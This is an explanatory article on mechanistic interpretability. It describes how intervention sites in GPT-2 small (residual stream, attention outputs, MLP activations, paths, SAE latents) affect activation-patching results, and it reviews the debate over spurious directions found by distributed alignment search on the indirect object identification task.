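# How the choice of intervention site changes causal conclusions about transformers

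## Where one can intervene in a transformer, and what a patch measures

Research in mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Much of it concerns transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. A transformer takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a vector for each token at each layer, and outputs a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. To learn which intermediate values matter for a given behaviour, researchers overwrite some of them while the model runs and observe how the output changes. The set of values an experiment overwrites is its intervention site.

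The effect of an intervention often depends on its site. For the same behaviour in the same model, overwriting one vector can have a strong effect while overwriting its neighbour has none, and researchers then have to decide which result describes the model. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) therefore sorts the whole field by the kind of unit each study intervenes on, whereas earlier surveys sorted it by method.

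### Through one block of GPT-2 small

Many of the experiments use GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It is tiny by present standards, which makes it easy to analyze. It has 12 blocks, also called layers, each with an attention layer of 12 heads followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer.

For the last token of the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", the model begins with a vector of 768 numbers, the sum of one vector for the token "in" and one for its position in the sequence. This sum is the starting value of the *residual stream*, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

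Attention comes first, and it is the only place where information moves between tokens. Each head computes a query from the residual stream at the current position, and a key and a value from the stream at that position and every earlier one. The head gives more weight, or "attends" more, to positions whose keys better match the query. It sums the values using these weights, and a final matrix turns the resulting 64 numbers into a vector of 768. This vector is the head's *attention output*, and the block adds the outputs of all twelve heads to the residual stream. Some experiments instead overwrite the 64 numbers before the final matrix combines the heads, which is a slightly different site.

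The MLP layer works on one position at a time. A first matrix expands the updated residual stream to 3,072 numbers, and a nonlinear function (GELU, which passes large positive numbers and flattens most negative ones) acts on each. The results are the *MLP hidden activations*, and each of the 3,072 coordinates is a neuron. A second matrix, the down-projection W_out, compresses them to 768 numbers again. These form the *MLP output*, which the block adds to the stream. Without the normalisation and bias terms, the whole block comes to three lines, where r is the residual stream, h_j the output of head j and a the hidden activations:

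r′ = r + h_1 + … + h_12

a = GELU(W_in r′)

r″ = r′ + W_out a

Attention heads and MLP layers add their outputs to the residual stream. If a researcher overwrites one of these outputs, everything else in the stream still reaches later layers through the residual connection, a route called the bypass. If she overwrites the residual stream itself, nothing that earlier layers computed at that position gets past the change. For this reason, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) calls the stream at the last token a full bottleneck.

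The residual stream at a given position is a bottleneck for that position only. Heads in later layers still take keys and values from the other positions, where the stream still carries the original prompt. Replacing the stream at every position would block that route too, but the experiment would be useless because, as Mueller and colleagues point out, the output would be exactly what the model gives on the other prompt. A patch at a single position shows how much of the relevant information has already arrived there.

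### Sites that the researcher constructs

One of the two remaining sites, neither of which appears in the three lines above, is the path. A head's output enters the residual stream and so reaches every later layer, but an experimenter can change that output for one chosen receiver and leave the original in place for all the others. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) introduced this technique as path patching. What counts as a direct path depends on the definition used. In that paper's experiments, a direct path from one head to another may pass through MLP layers but not through other heads.

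*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes two possible circuits that only path patching can distinguish. In the first, component A affects the model's output only through component B. In the second, A affects the model's output directly, while B takes A's signal as input and boosts or dampens the result. Overwriting all of A's output changes the answer in both circuits, but overwriting only the direct path from A to the model's output changes it only in the second.

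The other constructed site is the dictionary latent. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that researchers train to rewrite an activation vector h as a longer list f in which most entries are zero, and then to rebuild h from it:

f = ReLU(W_e(h − b_d) + b_e)

ĥ = W_d f + b_d

Each entry of f is a latent. Researchers hope that each latent represents one recognisable concept, which single neurons often fail to do. A transcoder resembles an SAE but learns a sparse code for predicting an MLP layer's output from its input. Neither the SAE nor the transcoder is part of the model. The rebuilt vector ĥ never quite equals h, so replacing h with ĥ alters the run even before the experimenter changes any latent.

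### Activation patching

Overwriting needs something to write. Activation patching takes the new values from a run of the same model on another prompt. With the pair that Makelov and colleagues use, it goes like this:

1. Run the model on prompt A, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and store the activations at the chosen site.
2. Run it on prompt B, "The Colosseum is in", but put the stored values in at that site and let all later layers compute as usual.
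3. Compare the logits of "Paris" and "Rome" with those of an untouched run on B.

If the patch makes "Paris" more likely relative to "Rome", the site holds something that differs between the prompts and affects the output. It may hold only part of the fact, since patched outputs usually fall between those of the two normal runs.

Patching cannot show where the model processes what the two prompts have in common. Both prompts here are in English and are completed with a location, so this pair cannot show where the model handles either property. Heimersheim and Nanda show how changing the prompt paired with the Colosseum prompt changes what is isolated. An Italian translation isolates the language, while a pair ending in "in the city of" and "in the country of" isolates which attribute the model retrieves.

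In causal analysis, a *mediator* is an internal variable through which a change in the input affects the output. Its indirect effect is the change in an output measure when the experimenter keeps the input fixed and sets only the mediator to another value. Activation patching estimates this effect by using the mediator's value from another prompt.

The direction of the patch also matters. The clean prompt is the one on which the behaviour occurs, and the corrupted prompt is an altered version of it. *Denoising* puts clean values into a corrupted run and tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour. *Noising* puts corrupted values into a clean run and tests whether the original values were necessary. The two tests can give different results for the same input. If a component needs correct input from both A and B, denoising A alone does not restore the behaviour, because B is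 still corrupted, but noising A alone breaks it. If either input is enough, denoising A restores the behaviour and noising A has no effect. Such interactions can distort the measured importance of attention heads.

Noising and denoising can also give different results because later components depend on earlier ones. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron uses both words to produce the answer. Noising finds the head, the neuron and both words, but denoising one component at a time finds only the neuron, because its stored value already reflects the earlier computation.

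Comparisons between intervention sites mean little if the rest of the procedure changes too. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) found that changing either the output measure or the corruption method alone could lead to different interpretations. They tested only denoising.

Some experiments use no second prompt. Instead, they ablate a component by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many inputs. The average is usually better, since zero is not a special value for later layers and the component's activation may never be zero.

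### Patching a single direction

A vector of 768 or 3,072 numbers can carry many things at once, so researchers often want to replace only a part of it. Let v be a vector of length one, and let act_A and act_B be the activations at the same site on the two prompts. Patching from A into B along v gives

act_B + (v·act_A − v·act_B)v

The dot product v·act measures how far an activation extends along v. The formula replaces B's component along v with A's and leaves everything orthogonal to v unchanged. The same method works for subspaces of several dimensions.

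Whether such a patch can do anything depends on what the next matrix does with v. Consider a matrix W with the rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1). It turns (3, 2, 5) into (3, 7), and it also turns (3, 4, 3) into (3, 7). Moving the input along (0, 1, −1) makes no difference, and the line of all such moves is the *kernel* of W. The directions at right angles to the kernel, here the plane through (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1), form the *row space*, and only an input's component in the row space affects the result. A direction can lie partly in each. The third coordinate axis splits evenly:

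(0, 0, 1) = (0, ½, ½) + (0, −½, ½)

In GPT-2 small, each MLP's output matrix, W_out, maps 3,072 hidden activations to a 768-dimensional output. Its kernel therefore has at least 2,304 dimensions, three quarters of the total, and changing the hidden activations along any direction in the kernel cannot affect the model's output.

Nobody can try every direction, so researchers search with an optimiser. The usual method is distributed alignment search (DAS), introduced by Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. A small example in the paper shows why such a search can be needed. A network receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, rotates the pair by 20 degrees to get hidden values h_1 and h_2, and answers "true" if h_1 + h_2 − 1.8 is above zero. It computes AND without error. If h_1 stored the first input and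 h_2 the second, then running the network on (0, 1) and patching in h_1 from (1, 1) should change the answer to "true". But h_1 + h_2 − 1.8 is then about −0.26, so the answer stays "false". If we instead undo the rotation, patch the first coordinate and rotate back, the value is about 0.08 and the answer becomes "true". The network does store the two inputs separately, but along directions that don't line up with its individual neurons.

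DAS learns the rotation. It rotates the activations of a base prompt and a source prompt, copies the chosen coordinates from source to base, rotates back, and runs the rest of the model. Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation, but not the model's weights, to reduce the mismatch between the output and what the researcher's hypothesis predicts. If the researcher allows a single coordinate, its axis is v. In the original method, the researcher fixes the number of coordinates in advance; Boundless DAS, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns it. The remaining coordinates hold whatever the hypothesis treats as irrelevant to behaviour, which *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls the behavioural null-space.

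The training signal comes entirely from outputs under patching, so it doesn't show whether the model uses v when nobody intervenes. The main dispute over the method is about this limitation. Makelov and colleagues reported that DAS can find an effective direction in an MLP layer that appears to take no part in the task. Such a direction is a *spurious mediator*. Patching it changes the output as if it carried a variable, though it does not carry that variable's effect in normal runs. Part of it may be a *dormant direction*, along which activations barely vary across normal inputs but would change the output if moved.

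In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that these cases are ordinary facts about distributed representations, not illusions. In their view, a good representation will usually lie partly in a kernel, as the third coordinate axis does above, so a kernel component is no evidence against it. Makelov and colleagues concede that calling an explanation illusory presupposes a true explanation, which is hard to define. Experiments can at least address the narrower question of what the site contributes when nobody patches it.

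### The indirect object task

Several of these arguments concern one behaviour, indirect object identification (IOI). The model is given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". John is the subject (S), named at positions S1 and S2. Mary is the indirect object (IO), and the final word, "to", is at the END position. Either name can come first in the opening clause, so a model can solve the task by detecting which position holds the repeated name and copying the other name. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher probability than the subject in 99.3% of 100,000 examples.

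"Interpretability in the Wild" traced indirect object identification in GPT-2 small to 26 attention heads in seven groups. A label such as 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, with both counts starting at zero.

| Group | Active at | Role in the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | the token after S1 | copies information about the subject's name one place forward |
| Duplicate token | S2 | attends to S1 and signals that the name has occurred before, and where |
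| Induction | S2 | gives the same signal by attending to the token after S1 |
| S-inhibition (7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10) | END | attends to S2 and steers the name movers away from the subject |
| Name mover (9.6, 9.9, 10.0) | END | attends to the indirect object and copies its name to the output |
| Negative name mover (10.7, 11.10) | END | attends like a name mover but lowers the logit of the name |
| Backup name mover (eight heads) | END | copies the name if the regular name movers are knocked out |

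The S-inhibition heads send two signals, one about the subject's name and a stronger one about its position. The position signal has only two values, first or second, which makes it a natural target for a patch along a single direction.

Wang and colleagues' account covers only attention heads. The model still did the task well when they knocked out any one MLP layer after the first, but it failed when they knocked out all of those layers together. They left the role of these layers open.

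### Measures

*Logit difference* is the logit of the correct answer minus that of a chosen wrong one, here IO minus S. For GPT-2 small on IOI it averages 3.56, which makes Mary roughly 35 times as probable as John. Heimersheim and Nanda trust it more than other measures because each component adds to the residual stream and therefore adds, more or less directly, to the logits. Probabilities respond much less evenly, since the same two-logit change can move a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting value. However, a patch that merely damages the model can also change the logit difference. The damage pulls the logits of all answers closer together, which looks like a partial recovery if the corrupted run favoured the wrong answer.

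*Fractional logit difference decrease* (FLDD) expresses the effect of a patch as a share of the original difference:

FLDD = 1 − (logit difference with the patch ÷ logit difference without it)

Zero means no effect, a negative value means that the patch strengthened the original answer, and anything above 100% means that the preference has reversed. *Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) instead counts whole answers. It is the share of patches after which the model gives the output that the hypothesis predicts. By the definition in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect score for every variable means that all possible interventions have the same effect in the network and in the hypothesised algorithm. In practice researchers test a sample of interventions, and the score depends on the sample, because a patch that does nothing still counts as correct on every pair for which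 the hypothesis predicts no change.

FLDD and IIA can disagree widely. Suppose a patch cuts the logit difference from 3.5 to 1.75 on every prompt. FLDD is 50%, but the model still answers "Mary" each time, so IIA on pairs that should flip is zero. Makelov and colleagues prefer FLDD because several components often perform one function together, and three that each remove half of the original difference would together reverse the answer. Wu and colleagues object that a ratio can be large even when the output barely changes. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, FLDD is already about 50%. Both points are sound, so FLDD suits a search for partial contributors where the model starts out confident, as it does on IOI, and IIA is the stricter test of a claim that one site carries the whole variable.

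*Circuit faithfulness* applies to a set of components rather than to one patch. The researcher ablates everything outside the proposed circuit and measures how much of the behaviour remains. When Wang and colleagues replaced the outside heads with their average activations on sentences with three unrelated names, the logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of it. However, a high score is not enough to identify the right circuit. A smaller version without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, but it matched the model much less well when they removed parts of both.

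In their survey, Mueller and colleagues use "faithfulness" more broadly, as one of four criteria for a good mediator. They define it as fidelity to the original model, and for tests of a specific hypothesis they measure a version of it by IIA. The other criteria are sparsity, which means using as little of the model as possible; generality, which means explaining the widest range of data; and selectivity, which means explaining the phenomenon in question and as little else as possible.

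No site does best on all four criteria. Whole layers are few, easy to search and general, but each carries too much information to be selective. Single neurons are sparse, but many respond to several unrelated concepts. Learned directions and subspaces can be both sparse and selective, but according to the survey they may not be faithful, because an optimiser can in theory learn a concept that the model does not have.

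## The same signal in the residual stream and in an MLP layer

Indirect object identification is a good test of what an optimiser finds, because earlier experiments had already suggested where the relevant signal is. In GPT-2 small, the S-inhibition heads send the position of the subject's name to the name movers through the residual stream. The MLP layer of block 8 lies between the two groups, and Wang and colleagues found no significant contribution from it. Makelov and colleagues searched for the position signal in this MLP layer and in the residual stream. DAS found an effective direction at each site, but further tests indicated that the two directions work for very different reasons.

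### One search at two sites

The experiment patches between prompts such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" and the same prompt with "John and Mary". The right answer to both is "Mary", so copying a finished answer from one run to the other would change nothing. A patch that transfers only the position signal should make the name movers attend to the wrong name, so that the model answers "John", which it does on neither prompt without the patch. A successful patch therefore has to act on an intermediate step.

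DAS learned one direction, v_MLP, in the 3,072 hidden activations of MLP 8, and another, v_resid, in the 768-dimensional residual stream after block 8. Both were trained at the final token to raise the logit of the name implied by the transferred position, relative to the other name. The test sentences used a template, names, objects and places that did not appear in training. Without a patch, the model's logit difference on these sentences averages about 3.3.

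Another direction, v_grad, is the average gradient of the difference between the name movers' attention scores for the two names, taken with respect to the residual stream after block 8. It was found without training on patched outputs. Moving the residual stream along v_grad shifts these heads' attention between the names as efficiently as possible.

Makelov and colleagues then split each direction into a part in the kernel of a later matrix and a part in its row space, and patched along each part separately. For the MLP direction, the later matrix is the down-projection W_out. For the residual directions, they had to substitute the name movers' query matrices.

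| Site | Patched part | FLDD | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP 8, hidden activations | all 3,072 values | −8% | 0.0% |
| | v_MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| | row-space part of v_MLP | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| | kernel part of v_MLP | 0% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream after block 8 | all 768 values | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| | v_resid | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| | row-space part of v_resid | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| | kernel part of v_resid | 13.9% | 0.4% |
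| | v_grad | 111.5% | 45.1% |
| | row-space part of v_grad | 106.5% | 40.6% |
| | kernel part of v_grad | 2.2% | 0.0% |

In the residual stream, the whole vector, the learned direction and its row-space part all reverse the model's average preference, but they fall short of the 200% that would be a complete reversal. This may be partly because the S-inhibition heads also send a weaker signal about the subject's name, which is the same in both sentences and still steers attention away from "John".

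In the MLP layer, replacing all the hidden activations slightly strengthens the right answer, but replacing them along one direction removes almost half of the logit difference. A researcher who patched only the whole layer would conclude that it plays no part in the task, while one who ran only DAS might add it to the circuit. The numbers are not in dispute. Wu and colleagues repeated both searches in a wider comparison of sites and got IIAs of about 70% in the stream and 4% in the MLP layer.

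### How a patch can work when neither of its parts does

A patch along v changes the output only if the activations on the two prompts differ along v and the output responds to movement along v. But one component of v can meet the first condition while another meets the second.

Let Δ be the difference between the activations on the source prompt and those on the prompt that receives the patch. Take a unit vector d in the kernel of W_out along which the prompts differ, so that d·Δ is large but W_out d = 0. Take another unit vector s in the row space that is dormant, so that s·Δ = 0 although moving the activations along s would change the answer. Now patch along their combination, v = (d + s)/√2. The patch adds (v·Δ)v to the hidden activations, and

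v·Δ = (d·Δ)/√2

W_out v = (W_out s)/√2

change in MLP output = ½ (d·Δ) W_out s

Patching along d alone has no effect on the answer because W_out maps d to zero, and patching along s alone has no effect because the activations don't differ along s. When the patch is along v, the difference along d determines how far the activations move, and part of that movement is along s, which affects the answer.

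The factor ½ is the largest possible. If v mixes d and s with weights cos α and sin α, the factor is cos α sin α, which peaks when α is 45 degrees and the weights are equal. The direction DAS found in MLP 8 is close to this optimum, with a kernel part of length 0.65 and a row-space part of length 0.75.

Makelov and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes one number x, multiplies it by the weights (1, 0, 1) to get three hidden values, and multiplies those by (0, 2, 1) to get the output:

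(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x)

y = 2h_2 + h_3 = x

The network copies its input. The value h_1 varies with x but has no effect on the output, h_2 would affect the output but is always zero, and h_3 carries x to the output. Suppose the network runs on x = 1 and the patch takes its values from a run on x = 5.

| Patched part | Hidden values after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
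| h_1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h_2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h_1 and h_2 together | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h_3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 has the same effect on the output as patching h_3, although h_3 stays at 1. It changes the output by setting h_2 to 2, a value that no input produces. Copying both h_1 and h_2 in full replaces more of the hidden state but has no effect on the output, because it sets h_2 to zero.

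MLP 8 shows approximately the same pattern. Its output along v_grad depends only weakly on the order of the names without a patch, but strongly and in the opposite direction after a patch along v_MLP. Patching the row-space part of v_MLP alone gives an FLDD of 13.5%, so that part is not perfectly dormant. If the logit difference changes in proportion to the MLP's output, this figure and the lengths of the row-space and kernel parts imply that about five sixths of the movement along v_MLP comes from variation in the kernel.

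The gap between part and whole has a more general explanation. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, proved that, to first order, patching along a unit vector v changes the output by

(v·Δ)(v·w)

where w is the gradient of the output at the patched site. They also proved that the effects of orthogonal parts add up to the effect of patching the whole state. A part can therefore exceed the whole only if the rest of the state moves the output back. In the three-unit network, which is linear, the sums are exact. The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 contributes +4, (1, −1, 0)/√2 contributes −4 and h_3 contributes +4, which gives the total change of 4. By the same approximation, everything in MLP 8 apart from v_MLP contributes about −55 percentage points of FLDD. In the residual stream, everything apart from v_resid contributes about −17 points.

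If an optimiser can choose any direction and its objective rewards a larger effect without limit, it will settle on the direction halfway between Δ and w, rather than on h_3 or (1, 1, 0)/√2. In the example, that direction changes the output by 8.3, more than twice the difference between the two inputs. Makelov and colleagues trained DAS to maximise a logit difference, so its higher score than the whole-stream patch (140.7% against 123.6%) is not evidence that it isolates the position signal more cleanly.

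### Why an MLP layer is a likely place for such a direction

One reason is that an MLP layer usually has more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions. An MLP with n neurons that writes to a residual stream of width m has a kernel of at least n − m dimensions, which is three quarters of the hidden space in GPT-2 small. Makelov and colleagues give a fourfold expansion as the ratio in popular architectures, and at that ratio the share is the same for any model size. With a stream 8,192 wide, the kernel would have at least 24,576 of the 32,768 hidden dimensions.

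As well as being large, the kernel must contain a direction that varies with the feature in question, and the row space must contain a dormant direction that can change the answer. Makelov and colleagues argue that both directions will usually exist in any MLP layer between two components that communicate. Suppose an early component writes a feature into the residual stream along some direction f, a later component uses it, and the MLP layer in between has no role in the task.

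In GPT-2 small, W_out has full rank and nearly all of its singular values are well above zero, so for any feature direction f there is a pattern u of hidden activations with W_out u = f. This u is the dormant direction. Moving the hidden activations along u writes the feature into the stream just as the early component does. Because the layer normally adds nothing to this feature, the activations along u should hardly vary with it.

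It is harder to show that the feature also produces variation in the kernel. The MLP layer reads from the stream, where the feature is already present, and its first matrix also has full rank, so the feature survives up to the nonlinearity. GELU or the projection onto the kernel could then destroy it. To check this, Makelov and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on ordinary web text and compared inner products between differences of activations before and after these two steps. The inner products before the steps predicted those after them with an r² of about 0.8 or more in every layer except the first. They also proved that if the two sets of inner products were exactly proportional, any two classes separable by a plane before the steps would remain so afterwards.

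In a more direct test, they used linear regression to predict the stream's position along randomly chosen directions from an MLP's hidden activations. The regression explained 71% of the variance on average. They also trained a classifier on the hidden activations to detect whether a small random vector had been added to the stream or subtracted from it. The classifier was right 87% of the time when the vector had 1% of the stream's length, and 99.6% of the time at 10%. Both tests used the full hidden activations, not only their kernel part, so they support the step through GELU more directly than the step into the kernel.

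The argument makes such directions likely but doesn't establish how strong their effects are, and Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that they may be weaker than the real signal. All the measurements behind it come from GPT-2 small. DAS also worked better in some MLP layers than in others. FLDD was highest in layer 8, high in the neighbouring layers, where some of the circuit's heads lie, and low elsewhere. This fits the view that a layer contains such a direction because it lies on the signal's route.

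A control with random weights supports that account. Makelov and colleagues built an MLP layer with random weights and biases, scaled to match the norm of MLP 8's output. They fed it the same input as MLP 8 and trained DAS on its hidden activations. To avoid disrupting the model, they left MLP 8 in place and added to its output only the change that the patch caused in the random layer's output. DAS found a direction that reduced the logit difference even more than v_MLP did. Because the random layer was never trained, the direction's effect must depend on the information that reaches the layer and on the components that read its output.

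MLP 8 might still represent the position of the name, but in too many dimensions for a single direction to capture well. Makelov and colleagues therefore repeated the search with 100-dimensional subspaces. They then split each of the 100 basis vectors into a kernel part and a row-space part, and patched the 200-dimensional subspace that these parts span, which contains the original subspace.

| Site | 100 dimensions: FLDD | IIA | 200 dimensions after the split: FLDD | IIA |
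|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP 8, hidden activations | 62% | 13% | 17% | 2% |
| Residual stream after block 8 | 190% | 89% | 200% | 86% |

Copying more of the source activation removed most of the effect in the MLP layer but made almost no difference in the residual stream. The MLP result would be odd if the 100 dimensions held a real representation of the position, because the additional values came from the same source run. The three-unit network behaves like the MLP layer when a patch of h_1 and h_2 together replaces a patch along (1, 1, 0)/√2.

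All of this depends on the freedom to combine directions, which is one reason to patch single neurons in such a layer instead.

### What the residual stream does and does not guarantee

The position signal can bypass MLP 8 but not a patch of the residual stream at the final token. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend running DAS at bottlenecks, especially the residual stream.

The kernel test is harder to apply in the residual stream. An MLP's hidden activations reach the rest of the model only through the matrix W_out, but many components read from the residual stream. After block 8, no direction lies in the kernel of all of them, because the query matrices of the later attention heads alone span all 768 dimensions. Makelov and colleagues therefore used only the query matrices of the three name movers. Each has 64 rows, so together they have a row space of 192 dimensions, a quarter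 of the stream.

A random vector would have half of its length in that row space, compared with 91% for v_resid and 98% for v_grad. Removing the part of v_resid outside the row space lowers its FLDD only from 140.7% to 127.5%. That part alone has an FLDD of 13.9%, whereas a true kernel component would have no effect. Other heads evidently respond to it, and Makelov and colleagues suspect that this is also why v_resid outperforms v_grad.

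A substitute chosen from the known circuit cannot confirm that circuit independently, but two further checks help. First, the cosine similarity of v_resid and v_grad is 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions of this size, even though DAS did not use any information about the name movers. Second, Makelov and colleagues measured how much each head and MLP layer writes along v_resid in normal runs. Only the S-inhibition heads write different amounts for the two orders of names. MLP 8 does not, even though W_out maps v_MLP to roughly the same direction as v_resid. Patching the layer along v_MLP therefore makes it write a signal that normally comes from the heads.

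Later researchers have relied on the recommendation. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) defends its patching experiments partly because they use the residual stream, and also because its method chooses subspaces for their statistical independence, not the size of their effects. The plane of h_1 and h_2 in the three-unit network shows why this could help. There h_2 is constant and therefore independent of h_1, but the projections onto (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0) are always equal. Selecting for independence would therefore not favor the misleading direction.

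Effects can also be inflated in the residual stream. Tanyel and Ayvaz worked entirely with residual-stream sites and compared each learned direction with a patch of the whole state at the same site. Just before the output, directions learned by DAS with the usual cross-entropy loss had a larger effect than the whole-state patch on almost all tasks. In one example, a film review processed by Qwen2.5-0.5B, the learned direction moved the answer three times as far as the whole-state patch did. Inside the network, the learned direction had the larger effect at most sites, including some where the whole-state patch had no significant effect, and it did so mostly by changing later attention. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained DAS to match the effect that the network itself produces. The 2023 recommendation still removes the bypass at the patched position, but a learned direction in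 the stream also needs to be compared with a whole-state patch.

### Can the right direction fail the kernel test?

Wu and colleagues object that the kernel test would also reject directions that everyone accepts. Their example is the three-unit network, in which Makelov and colleagues treat h_3 as the faithful direction. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so their row space is the line through (0, 2, 1), and h_3 splits into

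(0, 0, 1) = (0, 0.4, 0.2) + (0, −0.4, 0.8)

with the row-space part first. Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along h_3 gives 5. Using only the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) gives 1.8, a change of 0.8 instead of 4. The faithful direction keeps 20% of its effect and would count as an illusion.

The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on the length of the vector. The patching formula assumes a vector of length one, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) has length 0.45. The length enters twice, once in measuring the difference and once in adding it back, so the effect shrinks by the square of the length, 0.2. The same calculation for (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives a row-space part with squared length 0.4:

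| Direction | Row-space part | Effect kept, part as it is | Effect kept, part at length one |
|---|---|---|---|
| h_3 | (0, 0.40, 0.20) | 20% | 100% |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (0, 0.57, 0.28) | 40% | 100% |

Both directions do badly without normalisation, the faithful one more so, but both keep their full effect with it. Normalisation removes the gap in this network, although Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that the original code normalises the parts and that this makes the gap larger. A cross term in their formula does grow, but it equals the gap only when the two parts sum to the original direction, and after normalisation they no longer do.

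The objection therefore does not show that the normalised test rejects h_3. It exposes a different weakness: the test cannot distinguish h_3 from the misleading direction here, because the network has only one output. Its row space is a line, so every direction that can affect the output has the same row-space part once that part is scaled to length one.

The difference becomes visible if we change the network so that a matrix with rows (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 1) computes 2h_2 and h_3 separately, and a later step adds them. The network still copies its input, but the kernel of the matrix now contains only the h_1 direction. The h_3 direction lies entirely in the row space and keeps its full effect. The row-space part of (1, 1, 0)/√2 is now h_2 alone, which is dormant, so its effect falls to zero. GPT-2 small's W_out has 768 outputs and is much closer to this version of the network, so the test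 can separate directions there.

Wu and colleagues argue more broadly that a good representation will usually lie partly in a kernel, because a network's inputs move its activations through a limited region that need not be orthogonal to the kernel of the next matrix. That is true, but a kernel component does not by itself make a direction fail the normalised test. Suppose that the activations on two prompts differ only along v, so that Δ = cv for some number c. Patching along the normalised row-space part then transfers exactly the row-space part of cv. The rest of cv lies in the kernel, so leaving it out does not change the output, however large it is.

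A direction fails the test when its movement comes disproportionately from the kernel, as v_MLP's does. The drop from 46.7% to 13.5% shows that most of the patch's effect depends on variation that W_out removes in a normal run. MLP 8 could still have a role in the task, and patching all its hidden activations, which gives an FLDD of −8%, is better evidence about that. Even if v_MLP had passed, this would not have shown that it is the model's own representation, since (1, 1, 0)/√2 passes in the one-output network.

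### Whether "illusion" is the right word

The two sides of the disagreement overlap. Atticus Geiger, who developed DAS with colleagues, co-wrote both the reply and the version of Makelov and colleagues' paper that appeared at the ICLR conference in 2024.

Part of the dispute is whether DAS found anything in MLP 8 that could mislead a careful user. Wu and colleagues read an IIA of 4.2% as a failure to find relevant structure. In their own work on the language model Alpaca, they report IIAs of around 85% even on difficult test sets. Makelov and colleagues' reason for preferring FLDD applies here, because four heads write the position signal and three others mainly read it. A user who required a high IIA would have rejected v_MLP, but that requirement would not always protect them. In Makelov and colleagues' experiments on factual recall, directions in MLP layers often do change the model's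 answer, although Wu and colleagues object to training and testing each direction on the same pair of facts.

The deeper disagreement is about what counts as part of a model's computation. The −8% for the whole layer is compatible with either of two descriptions. Either MLP 8 plays no real part in the task, or it contains two subspaces that carry the position signal with opposite effects. These effects normally cancel, but the subspace patch changes only one of them. In the three-unit network, the two subspaces are the directions (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0), which contribute +x and −x. Wu and colleagues point out that the network can then be read as computing x − x + x, which copies the input in two different ways. They regard this as a real case of one network with several correct explanations.

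The choice looks even more arbitrary when the axes of the hidden layer are rotated, because the network's behaviour gives no reason to prefer the original axes. Makelov and colleagues themselves give a rotation after which (1, 1, 0)/√2 carries the input to the output, (−1, 1, −2)/√6 is disconnected, and (−1, 1, 1)/√3 is dormant.

In GPT-2 small, the corresponding rotation would have to mix the MLP's hidden activations with values in the residual stream that bypass the layer. Makelov and colleagues reject such mixtures because attention heads and MLP layers seem to do different things. Studies have mostly traced the manipulation of text in the prompt to attention heads, and the recall of facts and common word pairs to MLP layers. This supports keeping the components separate, but the evidence comes from other tasks. Makelov and colleagues accept that the label "illusory" would be much harder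 to defend if one could freely redraw the boundaries between components.

They also doubt that strong signals which cancel almost exactly are common. Some cancellation does occur between whole components, since GPT-2 small's negative name movers counteract its name movers. But if their argument about intermediate layers is right, the cancelling description would apply to every MLP layer between two communicating components, and most studied circuits involve only a few layers. They conclude that at least some of these directions must be illusory, even if no experiment shows whether the direction in a particular layer is.

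Wu and colleagues are right that the patch reveals a fact about the network, since moving these hidden activations along v_MLP does shift the answer. The word "illusion" applies only to the further claim that MLP 8 supplies the position signal in normal runs. The control with random weights is the strongest evidence against that claim, because the search succeeds equally well in an untrained layer, so its success in MLP 8 is not evidence of what that layer learned in training.

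## Attention outputs: one signal spread over many heads

Patching the residual stream after block 8 shows that the position signal has reached the final token by then, but not which component put it there, because the stream is the sum of everything that earlier layers wrote. Wu and colleagues therefore ran the same search at seven sites in every layer of GPT-2 small, all at the final token.

At each site, DAS learned one direction for a variable with two values: whether the subject's name comes first or second. The researchers trained it on 200 pairs of prompts built from two sentence templates and tested it on a third template. These are the approximate scores for six of the sites in layer 8:

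| Site in layer 8 | IIA |
|---|---|
| Block input (the residual stream after block 7) | 11% |
| Attention output, all heads together | 48% |
| MLP input | 0% |
| MLP hidden activations | 4% |
| MLP output | 0% |
| Block output (the residual stream after block 8) | 69% |

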